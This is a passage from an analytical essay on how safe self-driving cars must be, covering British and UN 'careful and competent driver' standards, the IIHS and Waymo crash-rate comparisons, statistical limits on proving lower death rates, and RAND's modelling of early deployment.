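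The government of the day proposed the competent and careful driver as the benchmark. In its consultation, 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the machines could drive that well or that the standard would reduce collisions. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not measure public opinion.

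Six workshops commissioned by the Department for Transport in three places in the UK give better evidence of what the public thinks. Participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than average driving. They found the phrase ambiguous but could easily describe the behaviour it suggested, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed. They rarely thought of it as a crash rate. One person suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. A separate report by the consultancy DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent could significantly raise public support for self-driving vehicles.

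In June 2026 the department published a draft statement for consultation. It set the minimum at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. The draft has ten principles, under which a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
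4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. take account of the place where it operates.

Most of these principles describe behaviour that an examiner could watch for. Principle 3 covers Koopman's complaint, since a hidden child is a potential hazard before anybody sees her. Principle 10 also limits which human data a company may use for comparison. The drivers in the data must be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a company could not satisfy the principle by beating an average that includes drunk drivers. They must also have driven in comparable places and circumstances.

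The department gave several reasons for not setting a higher standard. Nobody had defined a measurable one, and respondents who described driving that was better than careful and competent mostly listed the behaviours of careful and competent driving. A higher British standard might add to the international requirements, slow authorisation and so delay the safety benefits. The department also declined to require a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, because Britain has no large fleet yet from which to collect the data, collision rates vary between kinds of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. The results would arrive only after the vehicles were in use.

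A related proposal would require a machine to match the safest few per cent of drivers. Goodall shows why this is hard to apply. The 3,546 people in the American study had only 1,148 crashes, so a large share had none, and a machine held to the 99th percentile might never be allowed to crash.

RoSPA agrees that the careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average one, but wants it to be "a floor, not a ceiling". It argues that even good drivers have lapses, and that a machine with better sensors and constant attention should do better. This disagreement with the government may be smaller than it appears, because no person is careful and competent at every moment. A machine that was would already have a better record than the people on whom the standard is based.

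The British plan is weakest where it infers safety from behaviour. The Department for Transport reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will improve. A driving test supports a similar inference about people, because someone who handles forty minutes of ordinary traffic well will usually cope sensibly with an unfamiliar scene. But the Go program KataGo played superbly in ordinary games and still lost to a trick that amateurs could learn. A car could likewise satisfy an examiner on all ten principles and still fail to act on a police officer's signal once a lorry hides him. The Act does at least require the government to report on the fleet's performance every year.

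### The United Nations standard

The United Nations forum adopted its rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists the new regulation as number 185. A week before the vote, the Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027. The draft the department quoted requires these systems to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver".

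The draft describes this as a "general concept", and the regulation makes it specific through requirements for testing, safety management and reports on how the cars perform in use. To show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, a manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as proof that the technology works.

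Britain and the United Nations word the standard in nearly the same way. Neither has set a speed for passing a line of stopped cars outside a school, so a manufacturer and a regulator could both accept the standard and still disagree about whether the car in Santa Monica met it.

### Can anyone define "careful" before a crash?

Two professional drivers may pass the same school at different speeds without either being wrong. If one of them hits a child, a court reconstructs the scene and decides what the driver should have foreseen. *Changing Lanes* objects to judging machines this way, because a machine needs its instructions in advance. If regulators decide only afterwards what was reasonable, they can always find that a slower car would have avoided the collision, so no machine could be cleared of fault.

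The objection has little force in this case. The crossing guard, the children and the stopped cars were there before the girl ran out, and an experienced driver would have understood what they meant. Pilots and doctors are also judged by what they should have anticipated, without every bad outcome being treated as a fault. But these replies address obvious scenes, and a car needs instructions for every street, including those where the danger is less obvious.

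Engineers can write one as a stopping rule. A car can stop in time if the distance it covers while reacting, plus the distance it needs for braking, is no more than the distance at which someone might appear:

vt + v²/2a ≤ d

With the same invented braking rate as before, the highest safe speeds are as follows.

| Distance at which a child might appear | Reaction in 0.3 s | Reaction in 0.7 s |
|---:|---:|---:|
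| 10 m | 22 mph | 18 mph |
| 6 m | 16 mph | 12 mph |
| 2 m | 8 mph | 5 mph |

A company could state these speeds before putting any cars on the road, so the standard need not rely on hindsight. Choosing *d* is harder. A child can step out 2 metres ahead from behind any parked van, but on most streets at most hours this hardly ever happens. Somebody has to decide how likely it must be before the car slows down, which means weighing risk against delay. Regulators can make that decision publicly in advance or leave it to the company's programmers.

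Records from the car make that judgement easier to review. An investigator can check whether the software had registered the crossing guard and whether this affected the car's speed, but nobody can check a human driver's memory in this way. Some people think it unfair to demand such an account from machines when no human driver has to give one. Changing Lanes replies that we would ask the same of people if we could, and that inspecting records after a collision is different from requiring every decision to be justified in advance.

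### Would careful machines be too slow?

The table also shows that an excessively cautious car, one that allowed for a child 2 metres away at every parked vehicle, would do 8 mph along most residential streets. Nolte and colleagues warn that rules that treat safety as zero risk could make automated vehicles useless or keep them off the road. A respondent to the British call for evidence feared that people would drive more aggressively around overly cautious vehicles.

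Changing Lanes describes how this could happen even without a strict rule. After each serious collision, the regulator asks why the car was driving at that speed. The answers become expectations, lawyers use those expectations to establish liability, and companies start to avoid busy streets where any incident would be hard to defend. The essay describes such an extreme outcome as doubtful, but harder to dismiss than the complaint about hindsight. It cites housing and environmental regulation, where informal expectations have hardened in the same way.

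How much extra caution delays passengers depends heavily on how widely it applies. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 200 metres outside a school adds 18 seconds to a journey. Driving five miles across a city at 10 mph instead of 20 adds 15 minutes, and many passengers would go back to driving themselves. So even someone who worries that self-driving cars will be too cautious has good reason to support extra care outside a school at half past eight.

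For that reason, Changing Lanes proposes fixed requirements only where the danger is obvious, such as school zones at opening time, construction sites and the streets around a stadium before a match. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat a bad outcome as proof of fault.

This is a sensible compromise, but the Santa Monica collision shows how much depends on where the boundaries lie. The 15 mph limit ended 40 feet before the point of impact, though parents were still letting children out of their cars past the end of the limit. A rule tied to the sign would have let the Waymo speed up just before it hit the girl. Basing the rule on the scene, with its crossing guard and queue of cars, would have kept the car slow, but only if the software could recognise a school drop-off.

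## What the crash record shows

Reconstructing one collision, like the one in Santa Monica, can help show whether a car was driving carefully. To learn whether a fleet is safer than human drivers, researchers need data on many crashes, the distance the cars drove, and human crashes counted in the same way. The main independent attempt at this comparison is the study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that estimated Waymo's crash rate to be 68 per cent below the human rate.

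The hard part of comparing driverless cars with human drivers was counting their crashes in the same way. Until June 2025, American rules made operators of driverless cars report almost any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or more than about $1,000 in damage, and often they don't report even those. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

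### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many of the reports described the same crash as another report. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, both had to report every Cruise incident. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two that were described in too little detail to judge, which left 736.

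For each of these, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. They always counted a crash that set off an airbag, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22 per cent of the 736, and included the maybes in the count to avoid favouring the self-driving cars.

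Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the period, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. The researchers calculated the human rate from police records for the same urban areas and years. People were involved in about 900,000 crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Both rates leave out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Both also count each driver's involvement separately, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice.

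The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, at 0.28 per million miles against 1.49. They ran into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, which is 40 per cent below the rate for human-driven cars, though with so few crashes the true rates could be the same. This is still some evidence against the worry that robotaxis cause rear-end collisions by braking oddly.

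### How much depends on the filter

Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 reports. Without the filter, all 372 would count, giving about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83 per cent above the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure a person would have reported gives 0.5 per million miles, 88 per cent below the human rate.

But the published result would be reversed only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 Waymo reports they set aside, because Waymo's cars would have had 203 crashes at the human rate.

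Teoh and colleagues dismissed some crashes that the police knew about. The federal files mention police involvement in 68 per cent of the "yes" crashes, 42 per cent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 per cent of the 577 dismissed. That 16 per cent is about 92 crashes, more than the 70 or so that they counted even though the files mention no police. They overlook this when they take the percentages as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high.

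If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, and the reduction is 59 per cent instead of 68. Even 83 may be too low, because people may call the police about a scrape with a robotaxi that two human drivers would have settled between themselves.

The study also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. An error in those figures is unlikely to explain the result, since Waymo would have had to report more than three times the distance it drove.

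### Differences between cities

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo's apparent failure in Austin is based on only two crashes. With one fewer, its rate would have been about half the human rate, and with one more it would have been over 50 per cent higher than the human rate. The 9.4 billion miles that people drove in Austin do little to reduce this uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the group with few events, as Waymo explains in its guide to the statistics.

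The true gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate in San Francisco is probably larger than the measured one. Waymo drove mainly inside the dense city, while the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs. The official estimate of human mileage there also jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues think may be an error. If the estimate had stayed at its 2023 level, the human rate for 2024 would have been 2.61 instead of 2.03.

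In Phoenix, the bias may be in the opposite direction. Arizona police record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, so their records include more minor human crashes.

The overall human rate of 4.06 also weights the cities by how much people drive in each, and Los Angeles makes up a far larger share of human driving than of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles instead gives 3.84, and the reduction becomes 67 per cent, so the choice of weighting hardly matters.

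### Streets, hours and drivers

Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Adjusting for this would require data on human mileage by speed limit, which nobody has. Slow streets have more junctions and parked cars, which may add crashes, but the crashes are milder. The difference in streets therefore probably favours Waymo more in the comparison of injuries than in the comparison of crashes.

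It was dark in 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes and 27 per cent of the human ones. TechSpot called this unexpected because some of the cars' sensors do not need visible light, but a taxi service does much of its business in the evening, which could explain the difference. If 41 per cent of Waymo's miles were in the dark, its cars would be no more likely to crash then than by day. Driving late at night is more dangerous for people, so not adjusting for the hour probably makes Waymo look worse than it should.

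The human average also includes impaired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept this because they wanted to compare the cars with people as they actually drive. Goodall found that "model" driving had a crash rate a third below average. Reducing the human average by a third gives 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 1.28 is still less than half of that. This correction is rough because Goodall's data included bumps too minor for anyone to report.

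Empty cars affect Waymo's injury figures, because nobody was aboard in 31 of its 64 crashes. In 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard, someone was hurt or the severity of any injuries was unclear, compared with 6 of the 31 crashes involving empty cars. On that combined measure, Waymo's rate was 75 per cent below the human one. If the empty cars had carried people and had the same injury rate per crash as the occupied cars, the gap would have been 66 per cent, about the same as the reduction in crashes of all kinds. Waymo's advantage on injuries therefore seems to come mainly from having fewer crashes and fewer people on board, rather than from milder crashes.

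Neither the IIHS study nor Waymo's own comparison covers freeways, so good results on city streets do not address the incidents that led California to bar Waymo from the state's freeways.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which now covers more than five times the distance in the IIHS study. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five cities, the fifth being Atlanta.

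| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or the driver's own car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo files the crash reports, as the law requires, and discloses its mileage voluntarily. Its researchers also built the human benchmark from police records and official mileage data, and published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Two of their adjustments matter a good deal.

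One correction is for injuries that people never report. Waymo assumes that police records miss 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes, so it divides the recorded rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent. The airbag figures are the hardest to dispute because they contain no such correction and because deciding whether an airbag fired takes little judgement.

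The other adjustment is for location. Crash rates vary within a city, so Waymo gives more weight to the human rates in areas where its cars drive most. This is sensible, but it has a very large effect in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. The correction for unreported injuries explains only part of the difference, and the choice of area probably explains much of the rest.

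San Francisco therefore has the largest injury reduction of any city in Waymo's data, at 90 per cent, and the smallest crash reduction of the three established cities in the IIHS study. Measured against the lower human figure, Waymo's 0.67 would be 47 per cent better instead of 90. The cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but how much better they do in that city depends heavily on which benchmark is right.

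The human benchmark comes from the same counties and is weighted by area, but Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust for the time of day, because official human mileage is an annual average. Quartz (2026) therefore overstates the match when it describes the human drivers in an earlier edition of this comparison as travelling identical routes in the same period.

Waymo's longer record settles some questions that the IIHS study left open. In that study, three cyclists were involved in Waymo crashes, slightly more than the human rate would predict, but the confidence interval ran from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times it. The longer record contains 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. It also covers 21 million miles in Austin, up from half a million in the IIHS study, and shows 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than expected.

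Rear-end collisions account for nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. There were 88 of them, 48 per cent fewer than expected, whereas collisions between vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent below the expected number.

In September 2026, Waymo used the injury figures to claim that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. That number is the roughly 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance minus the roughly 183 that happened, assuming one injured person per crash. The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have driven all those miles.

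But nearly half of Waymo's miles in California still carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If only half of the 271 million miles replaced human driving, human drivers would have had about 512 injury crashes, and Waymo would have prevented about 330. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, so the right number lies between this estimate and the one that assumes every mile replaced human driving. It depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled.

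### Insurance claims and newer cars

Waymo's cars are newer than most on the road, and new cars have better brakes and more driver assistance. Part of the company's lead might come from the vehicles rather than the software. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this using claims that other people made against the driver's insurance.

In 2024, Waymo released a paper, written by its own staff and Swiss Re's, that compared its insurance claims with those of human drivers. Swiss Re supplied the human claims, and Waymo supplied its own claims and mileage. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Average drivers would have had about 78 and 26, which makes Waymo's totals 88 and 92 per cent lower. Compared with people driving the newest cars, Waymo's totals were still 86 and 90 per cent lower, so the age of the vehicles explains very little of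 the difference.

Insurance claims are useful because they do not depend on police reports. They also roughly indicate who was responsible, since people claim against the driver they blame. But the injury result rests on only two claims, and the partner is less independent than IIHS because it has a commercial interest in insuring robotaxis.

### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Other companies' crash rates can't be calculated from public data because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars, 41 of them driverless, and 10 involving Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Cruise's 41 driverless crashes would match the human rate if its cars had driven 10 million miles without a driver, but would be twice that rate if they had driven 5 million.

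Waymo's results don't apply to companies with different sensors and software, such as Tesla. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, six months after the study period ended, and at first kept an employee in each car. It publishes mileage between crashes for its driver-assistance software, but that is a Level 2 system, which a person supervises.

The crash reports are also hard to use. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read had passages blacked out, and some companies blacked out the whole text. Phrases such as "minor damage" could mean many things. The researchers say that reading the narratives one by one is unsustainable as fleets grow, and they ask for standard descriptions of damage.

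The rules that took effect in June 2025 raised the damage threshold for reporting a crash closer to the one for human drivers. This should reduce the number of minor crashes in the data, but it also means that counts of them from before and after that month are not directly comparable. Waymo (2025) mentions the change in the release notes to its data.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

People care most about deaths, and here the record is thinnest. There were no deaths in the automated-vehicle crashes that IIHS studied. To see how little that proves, and where the 3/*M* rule for miles without a fatal crash comes from, suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *M* miles without one is then

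e^(−rM)

A fleet with no deaths has shown with 95 per cent confidence that it is safer than people if a fleet with the human death rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of doing as well. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *M* gives

miles needed = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND used this rule in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before selling them.

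The American death rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million miles, which lowers the required distance to 238 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported in June 2026 that its cars had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March. At the human rate, that distance would produce about 2.8 deaths, and the chance of none would be about 6 per cent. Even a record with no deaths would therefore have narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for showing that Waymo's death rate was lower than the human rate.

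### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

At least two fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck him and drove away.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95 per cent reduction. This implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers, so no more than three in that count can have been fatal. The count leaves out freeways and cities beyond the five, and Waymo lists a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

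With two deaths on the fleet's record, the 3 in the formula rises to about 6.3 and the required distance rises to 500 million miles. At its spring 2026 pace of about 51 million miles in three months, Waymo would reach that distance in a little over a year if nobody else died. The software would change several times in that period, which would make the older miles weaker evidence.

How strong Waymo's record looks so far depends on the human death rate used for comparison. At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 3.4 deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, and they would have about a one in three chance of two or fewer.

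But the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while the two Waymo crashes are listed only because a Waymo was involved. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On city streets in the same areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to have six such crashes over Waymo's distance, and the chance of two or fewer is about 6 per cent. This is encouraging, but one more fatal Waymo crash would raise that chance to 15 per cent.

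In both fatal crashes, another driver started the sequence of events. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault, so excluding such crashes from only one side of the comparison would be unfair. Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, and so does the IIHS study in its main results.

Teoh and colleagues also assessed fault, and judged that a driverless Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. If one driver were mainly to blame for each human crash, the matching human rate would be a little over 2 per million miles. On this evidence, Waymo's cars cause crashes about a tenth as often as people do. But the researchers judged fault from accounts that the companies wrote, which may leave out a car's own mistakes.

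### The sceptics' case

Waymo's critics mostly do not dispute that its cars have fewer crashes per mile. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Crash reports omit, for instance, the fire engines blocked and ambulances delayed during the San Francisco power cut, so even a very low crash rate would not resolve that complaint.

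Others distrust a company that supplies the mileage and builds the benchmark. The IIHS study is a good reply because it used a different method and a simpler benchmark and still found a large reduction. An earlier IIHS paper, from 2017, put the crash rate of Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, 64 per cent below the human rate. Both studies rely on the companies' crash reports, but hiding a crash that injured somebody would be difficult and legally risky.

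Phil Koopman has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough for anyone to know their death rate, and the arithmetic supports him. Waymo's defenders can point instead to its serious-injury crashes. There were three when 58 were expected, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. Fatal crashes are often similar to nearly fatal ones, so a fleet with so few serious injuries will probably have fewer deaths too.

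The inference is weaker for rare faults that do great harm, such as the one that made a Cruise car drag a pedestrian. A single such defect could change the proportion of crashes that are fatal. Koopman's argument is a good reason not to claim that robotaxis have cut deaths by 95 per cent, but it isn't evidence that they are as deadly as human drivers.

The transport writer David Zipper is more concerned about how much people will travel by car. He argues that cheap robotaxis could add traffic, and that cities already have proven ways to reduce deaths, such as slower streets and better public transport. Teoh and colleagues agree that extra traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit.

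Robotaxis with a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers would have to drive about three miles for every human mile they replaced before total crashes rose. If each journey needs an equally long empty trip, the distance doubles but crashes still fall by 37 per cent. This answers Zipper where passengers would otherwise have driven or taken an ordinary taxi, but not where they would have taken a bus that was running anyway. In that case the robotaxi replaces no driving, so all its crashes are additional.

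## How much safer than human drivers must a machine be?

Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers, but that does not settle how safe regulators should require self-driving cars to be. Proposals range from any improvement over human drivers to almost no deaths.

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and about 40,000 people die on their roads. The table shows how many would die if machines did all that driving, and how much extra travel would bring deaths back to the current number.

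| Machine's death rate | Deaths a year | Deaths a day | Extra travel that cancels the gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% below the human rate | 36,000 | 99 | 11% |
| Half the human rate | 20,000 | 55 | 100% |
| One fifth ("five times as safe") | 8,000 | 22 | 400% |
| One tenth (90% below) | 4,000 | 11 | 900% |
| One hundredth | 400 | 1 | 9,900% |

### The argument for accepting any improvement

The argument that "safer than people" is enough has four premises:

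1. What matters is the total harm on the roads.
2. The machine causes less harm than people do.
3. The machine replaces the human driving with which it is compared.
4. Delay costs more lives than it saves.

A machine that causes no more harm overall than the human activity it replaces has a positive risk balance. The idea owes much of its influence to the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed. Under the commission's rules, the state may license automated driving only if it is expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. If it meets that condition, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" do not rule out a licence. The commission added that society might have a duty to introduce such cars if they could prevent enough harm.

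The commission treated being safer than human drivers as only the minimum requirement for a licence. It put the protection of individuals above all utilitarian considerations. It excused only unavoidable risks, so a good average safety record would not excuse a hazard that the manufacturer could have removed.

The commission compared programming a car to minimise casualties with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so everyone has reason to accept a measure that lowers everyone's risk. But the comparison holds only if the programming reduces the risk to every road user equally. A fleet can lower total deaths while reducing the risk for some road users more than others, or even raising it for some.

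The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard go further in *When Human Beings Are like Drunk Robots* (2017). Goodall reports that they want automated vehicles to become compulsory once the vehicles are safer than average for other road users. Their title refers to the argument that nobody would allow a robot on the road if it drove as badly as a drunk, so a person who is much more dangerous than the available machine should not drive either.

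The German commission opposed forcing people to use the technology, because a free person may decline it and even take unreasonable risks. This is a good argument for people who endanger only themselves, but it is much weaker against Sparrow and Howard, who are concerned about the danger to others.

In a New York Times article quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". He points out that doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving patients a placebo. Crashes are the second most common cause of death among American children and young adults, and he thinks the evidence for driverless cars is now strong enough to require expanding their use rapidly.

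### The RAND model of early deployment

The claim that delaying automated cars leads to more deaths rests largely on the work of Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a program that calculates road deaths in each future year with and without automated cars. Its users choose how quickly the cars spread, how safe they are at first, how fast they improve, whether old ones can receive the improvements, how much the cars increase travel, and how ordinary driving changes. The program does not predict any of these.

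Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, they found that allowing the cars earlier could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. It saved more lives in the short run under most of the 500 sets of assumptions they examined, and in the long run under all of them.

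RAND illustrates the result with two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become 90 per cent safer by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. The cars then account for 80 per cent of miles after 30 years rather than 40, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

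A simple calculation shows where the difference comes from. In any year,

lives saved = D × s × e

where *D* is the number of deaths without automated cars, *s* is the share of miles that the machines drive, and *e* is the fraction by which they are safer than people. Suppose that *D* stays at 40,000 and that adoption and improvement follow straight lines between RAND's figures. The first two rows below then correspond to RAND's scenarios, and the other two change the assumptions.

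| Policy | Lives saved in 15 years | In 30 years | In 50 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start now, 10% safer | 57,000 | 300,000 | 840,000 |
| Wait 20 years, then start 90% safer | 0 | 48,000 | 432,000 |
| Start now, 20% more dangerous than people | 48,000 | 291,000 | 831,000 |
| Wait 15 years, start 90% safer, reach 80% of miles in 15 years | 0 | 216,000 | 792,000 |

RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumed that travel would grow, but in both calculations the early policy saves about 1.9 times as many lives as the delayed one. Only 7 per cent of the early policy's benefit arrives in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Most of its advantage comes from the head start in adoption, since the early cars already account for 40 per cent of all miles driven when the delayed cars first go on sale.

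The car in the third row starts out 20 per cent more dangerous than human drivers, but by year 15 it is as safe as the car that starts out 10 per cent safer than them. It saves almost as many lives overall. It would kill about 200 additional people in its first three years, when few such cars are on the road, but save far more people later. If releasing a dangerous car were the only way to start this improvement, anyone who cares only about total harm would have to favour releasing it. Kalra and Groves do not propose this, and the German commission's rule forbids it. Anyone who also rejects it must believe that the lives saved later do not fully justify the first 200 deaths, and therefore that total harm is not all that matters.

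The last row shows how much the effect of waiting depends on how the cars improve and how fast people adopt them. If the cars can improve without widespread use, and people then adopt them twice as fast, waiting 15 years reduces the number of lives saved over 50 years by only about 6 per cent, though it still means 84,000 fewer lives saved over the first 30.

Kalra and Groves assumed that cars learn mainly by driving many miles on public roads. Waymo's record suggests that fairly few miles can be enough. At its spring 2026 pace, the company drove about one in every 16,000 miles driven in America, yet it already reported an injury-crash rate 82 per cent lower than that of human drivers. That weakens the case for selling millions of cars that are barely better than people, but not the case for letting a small fleet learn, since Waymo's cars improved on public roads.

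Early deployment could also provoke a backlash. Kalra warned that public anger over one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. In the simple calculation, a ban soon after launch would have to last about 20 years to cancel out the benefit of starting early. China's suspension of new robotaxi permits in 2026 lasted several months.

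RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving company, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the research. Readers can check the argument themselves because its assumptions are public and its arithmetic is simple.

### When nobody knows how safe the car is

The RAND comparison assumes that the car's safety is known. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that a company deciding whether to launch does not know how safe its car is. It can resolve this uncertainty only by putting many cars on the road, but it cannot justify doing so while the uncertainty is so large.

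Suppose a developer records 100 million miles of road data, uses the data to simulate 10 billion miles, and then tests its cars for 10 million real miles without incident. If 50 different hazards each occur once per 100 million miles, each has a 37 per cent (e⁻¹) chance of being missing from the recorded data, so the developer would probably miss about 18. Together, the missed hazards would occur about once every 5.4 million miles. If one encounter in ten killed somebody, they would cause 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.26 for all human driving. A car could therefore pass the whole programme and still cause more deaths per mile than human drivers do.

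Small margins are especially hard to verify. A fleet whose true death rate was 10 per cent below the human rate would typically need to drive about 19 billion miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer. A fleet with one-fifth of the human rate would need about 400 million miles. This is a practical reason to ask for a large margin, even for someone who would accept a small one if it were certain.

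Koopman and Wagner propose allowing deployment on a reasonable expectation of safety if the company has tested as much as practicable and followed sound engineering methods. The company must then monitor near misses and correct their causes without waiting for deaths. They warn companies not to set a low standard at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults. The proposal avoids requiring proof of safety that only deployment could provide, but it relies heavily on the company's safety culture, which outsiders cannot easily inspect.

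### Whose driving does the machine replace?

Comparing a machine with the average driver assumes that it replaces average driving. If a machine that is 10 per cent safer than average replaces one of Goodall's "model" drivers, who crash a third less often than average, crashes on those trips rise by about 34 per cent. If it replaces somebody driving home drunk, crashes fall by much more than 10 per cent. Two equally safe fleets could therefore save very different numbers of lives, depending on whose driving they replace.

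Additional travel matters most when the safety margin is small. A fleet that is 10 per cent safer per mile would lose its whole benefit if travel grew by 11 per cent, and cars that let people sleep or work on the way could plausibly increase travel by that much.

Riders who switch from public transport are worse off than either calculation suggests. Goodall compiled American death rates from 2008 to 2017 for several ways of travelling.

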